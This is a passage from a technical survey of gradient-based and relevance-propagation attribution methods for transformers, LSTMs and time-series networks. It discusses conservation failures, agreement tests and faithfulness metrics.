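The word's score is then exactly the negative of the score for its position and segment. It can be large when the gradient's norm is large, but its sign depends on the angle between the gradient and a position vector, which has little to do with whether the word supports the prediction. The SST2 single-token results, a precision of 0.29 and a mean rank of 17, fit this pattern. In the texts where the planted token was not first, its rank must have averaged about 24, close to last in such short sentences.

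This version still assumes that the program scaled the whole sum *e* along the path and then multiplied the averaged gradient by *w*. Integrated gradients would match gradient × input only in that case. If the program scaled *w* and kept the position vector fixed, the direction of the sum would change along the path, and the two methods would usually disagree. The derivation therefore explains the published figures only if the assumption holds, which the experimenters' code could confirm or rule out.

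Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed to avoid such problems, but Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions for transformers overlook positional encoding, so their scores don't sum to the correct total.

Normalisation affects the gradient norm too. Doubling *e* to (2, 4, 12) halves the norm to 0.143 but leaves the output unchanged, so tokens with small embeddings get higher scores just because of their scale. Multiplying each token's norm by the standard deviation of its embedding would remove this effect. The planted tokens were new to BERT, and their embeddings could have been unusually small, although the position and segment vectors added to them would limit the difference in size.

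GPT-style models normalise inside the residual branch, so rescaling an embedding changes what the skip connection carries but not the first block's output. Gradient × input is therefore generally nonzero, but the path through the first block contributes nothing to it. If the first attention block copies information from one token to another position, gradient × input gives the original token no credit for that copy.

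### Conservation

Attribution researchers have studied this problem as a failure of conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the output being explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, applies the requirement at every layer. It starts with the output value and passes it backwards, and each layer divides what it receives among its inputs. For a linear layer with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j$, the basic rule divides the score in proportion to what each input supplied:

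$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Gradient × input follows the same rule in linear layers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this connection to find where gradient × input stops conserving scores in a transformer. For layer normalisation with stabilising constant $\epsilon$, they proved that the total before the layer is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

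where $y$ is the normalised vector. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, only about a thousandth of one percent of the total gets through. The zero derived above for BERT's embeddings is the limit of this formula when $\epsilon$ is zero.

The formula also applies inside BERT, where each block ends by normalising the sum of its input and its output. The scores of these two parts must add up to zero, so if the residual connection gets a score of +3, the block's output gets −3. BERT's residual connections don't prevent this cancellation, because normalisation acts on the residual path too.

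Attention breaks conservation differently. A token affects a head's output through the content it supplies and through the attention weights, and gradient × input counts both effects. If the token vectors and their matching scores *q* average to zero under the attention weights, Ali and colleagues show that the scores before the head exceed the scores after it by

$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

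Here *f* is the network's output and $y_j$ is the head's output at position *j*. The covariance is large when the head attends most strongly to tokens with a particular kind of content, as trained heads usually do.

One repair is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in each layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, and gradient × input on the modified network gives the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores. On SST-2, this took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 seconds for gradient × input on the unmodified network.

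Ali and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. They started from a text made only of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order from highest to lowest score, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where a larger area is better.

| Dataset | Random | Gradient × input | Attention fixed | Normalisation fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
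| IMDB | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

On all nine datasets, fixing the normalisation helped more than fixing the attention did, and on IMDB, fixing only the attention made the scores worse. This supports the view that normalisation is the main problem with gradient × input in transformers. The residual connections and the network's predictions were the same in every comparison.

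Gradient × input did far better than random in these tests even without the repair, which seems to conflict with the exact zeros derived for BERT. However, Ali and colleagues scored the position-encoded vectors in the first layer. If those vectors came after the embedding normalisation, the cancellation at that step would not affect them. Their text models also differed from standard BERT classifiers. The models started from BERT's embeddings and reached only 81.3% accuracy on SST-2.

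### Should attention weights get credit?

Treating attention weights as constants gives a token no credit for attracting or diverting attention. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues proposed rules that restore this credit in *AttnLRP* (2024). Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a token's content, the rules assign half of the score to each. They then pass the weight's half back through the softmax using gradient × input. *HiLRP* (2026) describes the rest of the method as an identity rule, which passes scores through layer normalisation unchanged.

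A small attention head shows how the three approaches differ. Its two tokens, A and B, have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and −1, and each token's matching score equals its vector. The softmax gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the head's output is 0.762.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
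| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Fall in output when the token's vector becomes zero | 1.03 | 0.03 | |

Only LRP with constant weights gives scores that add up to the output, but its score for B is negative even though zeroing B would lower the output slightly. B's negative content lowers the output, but its low matching score raises it slightly more by sending attention to A. Scores that add up to the output can therefore still have the wrong sign. AttnLRP gets the sign right here, but its scores don't add up because a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this missing part to the share of a score that a linear layer's bias absorbs.

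On real text, assigning relevance to attention weights doesn't always help. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing one token at a time. The scores matched that effect more closely when they bypassed the softmax, as in Ali and colleagues' version. So the better rule seems to depend on the model and on what one compares the scores with.

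In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to investigate mistakes by the open language model families Qwen3 and Olmo-3. They explained the difference between the logit of the first wrong token and that of an alternative token that would have led back to a correct answer. They could find such a pair for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The resulting scores were informative in some cases but not generally, so although AttnLRP conserves more of the signal than a plain gradient does, it has not made language model failures routinely explainable.

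### Gradients and LRP on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3

Arras and colleagues compared gradient scores with LRP in six language models. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They computed the scores for the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and a good method should give its highest scores to the subject.

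The table shows how often a word from the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, for correctly predicted sentences only.

| Model | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.080 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT-large | 0.080 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.823 | 0.779 |
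| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.747 | 0.885 |

On BERT-base, the gradient norm does as well as AttnLRP and far better than gradient × input. This matches the planted-token tests and extends their BERT result to natural text and to a task where the model fills in a word. On the Llama models, however, the gradient norm is barely better than random and worse than gradient × input.

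This is a serious problem for the residual-connection hypothesis, because all six models have residual connections. GPT-2 and Llama normalise inside the branch, which gives them clearer residual paths than BERT, yet the norm is worst in Llama. Residual connections are therefore not enough to make the norm reliable.

The three families also differ in their inputs. BERT received whole sentences, averaging 30 tokens, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the part before the verb, averaging 11. Random scores therefore do better on GPT-2 and Llama. Causal models also tend to have larger gradients at the start and end of a text, and the first and last tokens could easily take the top two places. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families.

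The subject, which a parser identified automatically, is also only presumed to be the correct answer. A model could get the verb's number from another word, such as "these". But the sentences contain misleading nouns, and the models still chose the right verb form 92% to 97% of the time, so the subject must usually have mattered. LRP also found the subject in Llama up to three times as often as the norm did, which would be surprising if the model were not using it.

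Gradient × input does better than random on BERT, but finds the subject only about two fifths as often as the norm does. This is roughly what we would expect if the size of its scores carried information but their sign was close to arbitrary, as the relation $g \cdot w = -g \cdot q$ suggests.

### How gates flatten gradients in an LSTM

The normalisation argument explains why gradient × input could fail on BERT and work on an LSTM, but not why the gradient norm missed so many planted tokens in the LSTM. The gates are a plausible cause of those misses.

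An LSTM applies a sigmoid or tanh to every signal it takes from a token, and these functions flatten when the signal is strong. Each step has its own gate values, so the flattening can differ from token to token. In the table, the gate starts at 0.5 and a token raises its input by *u*. The effect on the rest of the network is the same for both tokens, so only the gate matters.

| | Push *u* | Slope of the gate | Slope × push | Change in the gate if the push disappears |
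|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive token | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| Ordinary word | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The gradient is proportional to the slope, so its norm ranks the ordinary word far above the decisive token. Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the push and still ranks the decisive token first, but understates its effect by a factor of about 15. If the decisive token's push were above about 5.4, gradient × input would also rank the tokens wrongly.

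Saturation could explain the puzzling SST2 ordered-pair result, in which one planted token usually had a smaller gradient norm than most words but one of the two highest dot products. A token that the LSTM learned to rely on could plausibly have a large embedding that pushes gates or candidate values towards saturation. The same could happen in BERT's attention, but its feed-forward blocks use an activation function that keeps rising for large positive inputs. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has reported gate values at the planted tokens. It also requires the LSTM to have saturated more on pairs than on the single tokens in IMDB, which the gradient norm found every time.

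Gates also cause a conservation problem, because they multiply signals. If *z* is the product of a gate and a signal, gradient × input gives each of them the whole score of *z*, so the total doubles. In 2017, Leila Arras and colleagues introduced an LRP rule for LSTMs that gives the whole score to the signal and nothing to the gate. Ali and colleagues used the same idea when they treated attention weights as constants. They note that this approach performed better than gradient-based methods, including gradient × input, in earlier tests on LSTMs.

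The rule would give a word such as "not" no credit for closing a gate to the words that follow, even though that might be the word's main effect.

### Tests on hand-built LSTMs

Hao hand-built two LSTMs to detect whether a string of the letters *a* to *d* contained *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, with other letters allowed in between, and both did so perfectly. One kept counts of letters and completed pairs in its cell state. The other simulated a finite-state automaton, a machine whose only memory is which of a few states it is in, and its forget gate cleared the cell state at every step.

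He then repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputing the scores each time, until no pair remained. The table gives the percentage of each string he had to remove, averaged over 100 random strings, where lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Replacing each letter with zeros | 61.8 | 52.6 |
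| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Summed gradient components | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

The summed components rank letters exactly as the gradient mean does, so their failure is not evidence about the norm. In the counting network, LRP gave no credit to the first letter of a pair, whose only role is to let the second letter increase a counter. In the automaton network, gradient × input and LRP scored only the last letter when explaining the predicted class. Both networks are LSTMs and give the same answers, so architecture alone cannot determine how good a method is.

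Hao measured saturation directly by increasing the scaling parameter *u* of the counting network. For the string *accb*, gradient × input was zero for every letter once *u* reached 8, while integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at *u* = 64. The counter steps of the networks at *u* = 8, 16 and 64 differed by less than 0.001, but integrated gradients produced visibly different heat maps for them.

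The hardest case was a network that predicted the next closing bracket in strings such as "[ [". It used a tanh so steep that all gradient-based scores, including integrated gradients, were zero. The network's output depended on the matching open bracket, so the zero gradient did not mean that the bracket was irrelevant. LRP highlighted this bracket but often highlighted other open brackets too.

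LRP also had a failure of its own in the network that compares the number of *a*'s and *b*'s, where it gave zero scores to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of each. The counter returns to almost zero at the end of such a stretch, and LRP divides by that value plus a stabilising constant of 0.001. Hao tested 1,000 random strings while varying how close the gates were to fully open. With gates at about 0.982, only 0.2% of the strings had zero-scored stretches, but the network was right 90.1% of the time. With gates almost exactly at 1, the network was always right, but 99.8% of the strings had zero-scored stretches.

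This failure may come more from the implementation of LRP than from the idea behind it. Arras and colleagues proved that gradient × input on a suitably modified network gives the same scores as the LRP rules but requires no division. An *a* and a *b* that cancel in the counter can then still receive opposite scores, so the blank stretches should disappear.

The same modification could be used to test the BERT explanation directly, without retraining. One could hold the standard deviations in BERT's normalisations, including the one applied to the embeddings, constant during the backward pass and rerun gradient × input on the planted tokens. If its precision rose close to the norm's, normalisation would be the main reason for its failure on BERT. For the LSTM, recording the gates and candidate values at each planted token would show whether the tokens the norm missed were the ones where these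 values were saturated.

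## Transformers and recurrent networks compared on language and time series

The planted-token tests compared one LSTM with one transformer. Other researchers have applied the same attribution methods to several architectures in language modelling, text classification and artificial time series. Transformers usually do better than plain LSTMs in the comparisons with published figures, but the ranking changes with the score, the test and even the number of layers. The presence of residual connections does not predict the ranking.

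### Agreement tests on three language models

Ding and Koehn trained three language models on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles: a 3-layer LSTM, a 16-layer transformer, and a 4-layer quasi-recurrent network (QRNN). The QRNN does most of its computation with convolutions and keeps only a simple gated step between one token and the next.

Ding and Koehn's test resembles the agreement test that Arras and colleagues ran on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, but it covers pronouns as well as verbs. They call a noun that matches the expected form a cue, and a noun that doesn't an attractor. In "the consultant that loves the parents", "consultant" is the cue and "parents" is the attractor.

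A prediction of the next word depends on more than grammatical agreement. After "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" make "vote" likely but don't determine whether the verb is plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's output layer with a small linear layer trained only to predict singular or plural, or masculine or feminine, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The scores pass if the highest-scoring cue scores higher than the highest-scoring attractor when the model predicts the expected form, or lower when it predicts the other form.

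The datasets for number were PTB, with 1,448 news sentences, and Syneval, with 6,280 sentences built from templates. The datasets for gender were CoNLL, with 586 passages, usually several hundred words long, and Winobias, with 1,000 template sentences. The table gives the share of cases that passed, which would be about half for random scores. The SmoothGrad rows show gradient × input averaged over noisy copies of the input.

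| Model and score | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.683 | 0.643 | 0.459 | 0.680 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, gradient × input | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, gradient norm | 0.630 | 0.579 | 0.427 | 0.526 |
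| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, gradient norm | 0.604 | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.481 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

With gradient × input, the transformer passes 55% to 78% of cases and the LSTM only 29% to 45%. With each model's best method, the two are close on three datasets, and the LSTM leads on Syneval. On the long CoNLL passages, however, the transformer scores 0.956 and the LSTM 0.799, even though all three models predicted the expected gender there about equally often, in 71% to 76% of cases. Ding and Koehn therefore conjecture that recurrence weakens the gradient over many time steps and that attention avoids this problem.

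The QRNN fits this conjecture poorly. It is also recurrent, but gradient × input passes 0.669 of its CoNLL cases, almost the same fraction as for the transformer.

### Reversed signs on the LSTM

Vanishing gradients don't explain why gradient × input did so badly on the LSTM, because the test compares signed scores and shrinking a score doesn't change its sign. A distant cue with a score of +0.001 still ranks above a nearby attractor with a score of −0.5.

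In the CoNLL passages that Ding and Koehn chose, the last person mentioned before the pronoun is an attractor. Scores that simply favoured recent words would therefore fail whenever the LSTM predicted the expected gender and pass whenever it predicted the other one. The actual scores passed in 27% of the expected cases and 35% of the others, so in both situations the noun that should have scored lower usually scored higher.

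Random noise doesn't explain the low pass rates either, because it would bring them towards one half. A rate of 0.29 or 0.30 means the scores contain information about the prediction, but with the sign reversed.

One possible explanation is that the output's slope is misleading at the embedding itself but not over a wider region. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an embedding grows from zero, then dips to 0.95 at the embedding's real length. Gradient × input is negative there, although the token contributed 0.95. Integrated gradients would recover the 0.95, and SmoothGrad might give a positive score if its noise were large enough to reach beyond the dip. Both methods do improve most of the LSTM's scores. On Syneval, for example, SmoothGrad raises the pass rate from 0.304 to 0.950. Ding and Koehn did not plot the output around individual embeddings, so this explanation is still a guess.

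The gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot make sign errors. It beats gradient × input on all four datasets with the LSTM, but loses to it on three of the four with the transformer. This is the reverse of the planted-token results. Ding and Koehn conclude that the norm performs much worse overall, which is true when SmoothGrad is applied to both scores, but not for single gradients on the LSTM.

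The test is somewhat unfair to the norm, because an attractor that counts strongly against the prediction should have a gradient with a large norm, and the test marks this as wrong. The LSTM's lead over the transformer with the norm, on PTB and Winobias, is therefore weak evidence that its gradients are better. But the results do contradict a general rule that the norm suits transformers and gradient × input suits LSTMs. BERT normalises its embeddings, which can cancel gradient × input, and this may explain part of the difference between the two sets of tests, but Ding and Koehn don't report where their transformer normalises.

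The norm also provides the best support for their conjecture about recurrence. On CoNLL, the LSTM's norm passed 39% of the expected cases and 64% of the others, and the QRNN's passed 31% and 72%. A moderate bias towards recent words would produce this pattern. The transformer's norm passed 51% and 49%, which shows no sign of such a bias. So fading probably affects the recurrent models' gradients, but it can't explain the failures of gradient × input.

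### Stability under changes that should not matter

Ding and Koehn also swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender and measured the correlation between the scores before and after the swap. A correlation of 1 would mean that the relative scores stayed the same. These figures are for the expected form.

| Model | Dataset | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
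| LSTM | Syneval | 0.532 | 0.481 | 0.736 |
| QRNN | Syneval | 0.226 | 0.166 | 0.448 |
| Transformer | Syneval | 0.367 | 0.604 | 0.521 |
| LSTM | Winobias | 0.447 | 0.560 | 0.735 |
| QRNN | Winobias | 0.566 | 0.184 | 0.499 |
| Transformer | Winobias | 0.545 | 0.775 | 0.542 |

On Syneval, gradient × input is more stable on the LSTM than on the transformer, contrary to what the residual-connection hypothesis suggests. On Winobias, it is more stable on the transformer. Neither result measures local noise very directly, because replacing one noun with another moves the embedding much further than a small perturbation would.

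SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it can change the scores only if the gradient differs between copies. It raises the transformer's correlation by about 0.23 on both datasets. For the LSTM, it lowers the correlation on Syneval, while on Winobias it raises the correlation for the expected form but lowers it for the other. The transformer's gradients therefore appear to contain a lot of variation that averaging removes, despite the residual connections in every layer.

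This doesn't establish that the transformer is noisier than the LSTM. In the agreement tests, SmoothGrad improved the LSTM's pass rates more than the transformer's on every dataset. If its gains measured noise, the two tests would lead to opposite conclusions about which network is noisier. SmoothGrad may also help by moving the input out of a region where the gradient is flat or has the wrong sign.

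For a second test of stability, Ding and Koehn trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate the original, then compared their attribution scores. The LSTM and QRNN copies had one layer fewer, while the transformer's copy had 4 layers instead of 16. Gradient × input scores correlated poorly between original and copy in all three architectures, never above 0.37. SmoothGrad gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 on the transformer, even though its copy differed most from the original. No method exceeded 0.55 on the LSTM.

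The copies also show that a ranking of architectures can change easily. With integrated gradients, the QRNN's pass rate was 0.797 on Syneval and 0.768 on Winobias, while its copy with one fewer layer reached 0.981 and 0.974. On Syneval, the smaller QRNN outperformed the smaller LSTM (0.945) and the smaller transformer (0.917), each with its best method. Training by imitation may have contributed to the change, but both models were QRNNs. Ding and Koehn also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of small transformers and found no dependable pattern. They advise testing the exact model of interest.

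The original models also differed in quality. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, roughly as the number of equally likely choices. Perplexity was 37.7 for the LSTM, 32.1 for the QRNN and 18.0 for the transformer, which also had about 50% more parameters than the LSTM. A better language model may depend more cleanly on the right noun, which would improve its scores regardless of the path its gradients take.

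### Time series with known informative values

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the 2019 box experiments to 70 artificial datasets. Each example has 50 time steps with 50 features per step, and most datasets mark the informative values the same way as in 2019. The datasets combine ten layouts, which vary the size and position of the informative region, with seven random processes that generate the background.

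They compared a plain LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy. This removes a weakness of the 2019 experiments, in which some LSTMs were no more accurate than chance.

To grade the scores $R$, they took the highest-scoring values that together held a given percentage of the total score. If $H$ is this set and $I$ is the set of informative values, weighted precision and recall are

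$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{I} R}$$

They repeated this for percentages from 0 to 100 and measured the area under each curve. Architecture had the largest effect on precision and recall, while the attribution methods did not differ clearly from one another.

A follow-up by the same group, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, gives the averages for the ten layouts. Its models were all 99% or 100% accurate on 100 test examples per layout. The table shows the area for each method minus the area for random scores, so a negative number means the method did worse than random.

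| Network | Gradient, precision | SmoothGrad, precision | Integrated gradients, precision | Gradient, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.110 | −0.083 | −0.017 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | 0.061 | 0.102 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.188 | 0.075 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.125 |

The plain LSTM's precision was below random in all ten layouts. Random scores should have a precision of about the informative share of the grid, which is 36% in the two largest layouts and 9% in the smallest. The LSTM's precision was below random by 0.27 to 0.28 in the largest layouts and by 0.06 to 0.07 in the smallest. By this rough estimate, its precision was less than half the chance level in almost every layout, so its highest scores must have fallen systematically on uninformative values. This fits the earlier finding that an LSTM's scores concentrate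 on the last few steps, although here the network was certainly using the informative region.

The transformer's result is harder to explain. Ismail and colleagues used the original transformer design, which has short attention paths and residual connections, but its plain gradients were less precise than random scores in eight of the ten layouts. The LSTM with input-cell attention did considerably better, although it has no residual connections around its layer. SmoothGrad improved precision more on the transformer than on any other network, as in Ding and Koehn's substitution test, but it also cut the transformer's recall from 0.102 to 0.040.

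The TCN did best, and a TCN often has residual connections too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018), by Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun, describes a generic TCN built from residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its convolutions. Ismail's group cites this design and two others but doesn't specify which it used, though the group's published code could show this.

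Residual connections do not explain the ranking, whether or not the TCN had them. If it did, the networks with residual connections came first and third. If it did not, the only network with residual connections came third, behind two networks without them.

The length of the gradient's path explains somewhat more. A TCN's filters skip more steps in each successive layer. With filters of size 3 whose inputs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps apart, five convolutions cover 63 time steps, so the first input is about five operations from the output instead of 50 in a recurrent network. Input-cell attention also shortens the path. But the transformer's paths are short too, so short paths are not enough to make gradients precise.

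Part of the problem was how the data combined time and features. Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature within them. When Ismail and colleagues fed the same kind of data to an ordinary image network, which treats both axes alike, its maps distinguished the informative features. They also reshaped images of digits for the TCN, and its maps were clear when each image was a series of 784 steps with one feature but poor when it was 28 steps with 28 features.

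One method scores time steps and features separately. It measures how much the whole attribution map changes when one time step is masked, does the same for individual features within important steps, and multiplies the two scores. With plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a moving-box dataset, this raised the combined precision–recall area from 0.225 to 0.335.

Text attribution partly avoids this difficulty because it needs only one score per token, rather than one per embedding component. Attribution on time series is therefore a harder test than finding a word in a sentence, and the transformer's gradients may locate tokens better than its poor precision on time series suggests.

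### Training for cleaner gradients

The follow-up study's main contribution is a training procedure that aims to remove noisy gradients. For each training example *X*, the program ranks the inputs by their gradients, masks those with the lowest values to make a second example $\tilde{X}$, and runs the network on both. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

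The first term is the usual classification loss. The second measures how far the output probabilities for the masked example are from those for the original example, so it penalises the network for relying on inputs that had low gradients. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in every experiment. Accuracy hardly changed, but training on small colour images took about 75 seconds per pass through the data instead of 24.

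What a network learns can greatly affect the quality of its scores, even when the architecture stays the same. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* found large improvements in plain gradients for two of the four time-series networks. Their precision, relative to random, rose from 0.106 to 0.168 on the TCN and from 0.060 to 0.118 on the LSTM with input-cell attention. It fell slightly on the plain LSTM and the transformer, to −0.119 and −0.062. Integrated gradients became more precise on the plain LSTM, going from −0.083 to −0.024, but less precise on the transformer. The effect of this training therefore depends on the architecture.

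The procedure also gave sparser maps on ResNet-18, an image classifier with residual connections whose ordinary maps had high values scattered in the background. Although this result is only visual, it is another case in which residual connections did not prevent speckled maps.

On text, the study tested only bidirectional LSTMs. It scored explanations by comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring words are removed. On film reviews, the new training raised comprehensiveness for plain gradients from 0.200 to 0.240, compared with 0.056 for random scores. Gains on two other text datasets were smaller. The program ranked words by the sum of their gradient components, which is equivalent to ranking them by the unreliable gradient mean. Ranking words by the gradient norm might have produced a more useful mask, but the study did not test this.

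This training produces a different network, which may depend on fewer inputs, so better scores afterward don't show what the original network was doing. The procedure may be useful to a developer who can choose how to train a model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

### Human rationales and model accuracy

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared attribution methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, using three classification tasks. One measure was how well the attribution scores agreed with the words that people had marked as justifying the correct label. Gradient-based methods did best overall across the tasks and architectures.

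Agreement between attribution scores and the words people mark as relevant can't fairly rank the architectures, because it depends on the classifier's accuracy. A more accurate classifier is more likely to use those words, so its scores can agree better even if the attribution method describes all the networks equally well. Atanasova's group acknowledges that agreement doesn't prove faithfulness and treats its link to model performance as something to study.

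Their measure of faithfulness has a related problem. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest attribution scores, and measured the area under the curve of lost performance. On a balanced task with three classes, a model that starts at 90% accuracy can lose 57 percentage points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 37. The more accurate model can therefore get a larger area from equally good attribution scores.

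In another test, Atanasova and colleagues checked whether models that process a text similarly also get similar explanations. They compared only models of the same architecture, some trained from different random starting points and some with random weights, because they expected different architectures to reason differently. If architectures do reason differently, different scores from an LSTM and a transformer could both be right.

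### Why faithfulness scores don't transfer between architectures

Removing words also creates texts unlike any in the training data. A drop in accuracy may mean that the removed words were important, or that the model handles unfamiliar input badly. Because BERT saw many masked tokens in pretraining and an LSTM trained on ordinary reviews saw none, the same masks could disturb the LSTM more and make its attribution scores look better than they are.

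One remedy is to retrain the network on the masked texts, as *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* did. The masks are then part of the training data, but the retrained network can learn to use other words that carry the same information. Its accuracy may then stay high even if the masked words were the ones the original network used. A comparison between architectures would also depend on how well each one learns from the unmasked words.

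Images of handwritten digits allow a check on both approaches because their black background contains almost no information. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* replaced the highest-scoring pixels with black and used the resulting fall in accuracy as a reference. Neither replacing them with the average pixel value nor retraining after that replacement reproduced the reference curve. Text has no equally obvious neutral replacement. The artificial time series avoid this problem because the experimenters can draw replacements from the process that generated the background.

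Even with suitable replacements, a steep fall in accuracy doesn't guarantee high precision and recall. In the time-series benchmark, the methods that caused the steepest falls usually scored lowest on both. Replacing a few decisive inputs can change an answer, so a method can cause a steep fall while missing most of the informative values and highlighting many irrelevant ones.

The best score an attribution method can get also depends on the network. Suppose two classifiers are given a review with two positive words, and both output a logit of 3, which is a 95% probability that the review is positive. The first adds 1.5 to the logit for each positive word. The second sets the logit to 3 if at least one positive word is present. A perfect attribution method ranks the two words at the top in both cases.

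| Classifier | Fall after removing one word | Fall after removing both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the words up | 0.135 | 0.453 | 0.294 |
| Needs only one word | 0 | 0.453 | 0.226 |

No attribution method could exceed 0.226 on the second classifier. A raw score of 0.22 would be nearly perfect there but well short of the maximum on the first. Comparing architectures would require reporting each score relative to the best and worst possible scores for that network and text. Hao did part of this for his hand-built LSTMs by listing the best possible result. For a long text and a large network, finding these limits would require searching over a huge number of deletion orders.

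Two deletion measures can also disagree about a single network. For the bidirectional LSTM on a dataset of short sentence pairs, removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.117 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words, so the gradients were informative by this measure. But keeping only the words with the largest gradients lowered the probability by 0.420, compared with 0.366 for random words, which makes the gradients look worse than chance. The saliency-guided training study suggests that cutting a sentence down to a few words may itself disrupt the network.

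A newer family of measures uses soft masking, which avoids choosing a fixed number of words to remove. It scales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the other embeddings to zero. One such measure, Soft-NS, rewards scores whose retained words preserve the model's prediction:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

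Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the next-word probabilities for the original and masked texts, and $\Delta_0$ is the same distance when every embedding is zero.

This formula favours methods that give high scores to everything. Suppose one word in a ten-word text scores 1 and the other nine score 0.1. Soft masking keeps 1.9 words on average. If the other nine score 0.8 instead, it keeps 8.2 on average, and the prediction will probably change less, although the ranking is the same.

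Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while plain gradients kept 21 words and got 0.087. Random scores therefore rated better than gradients on this measure, apparently because they left nearly four times as much text in place.

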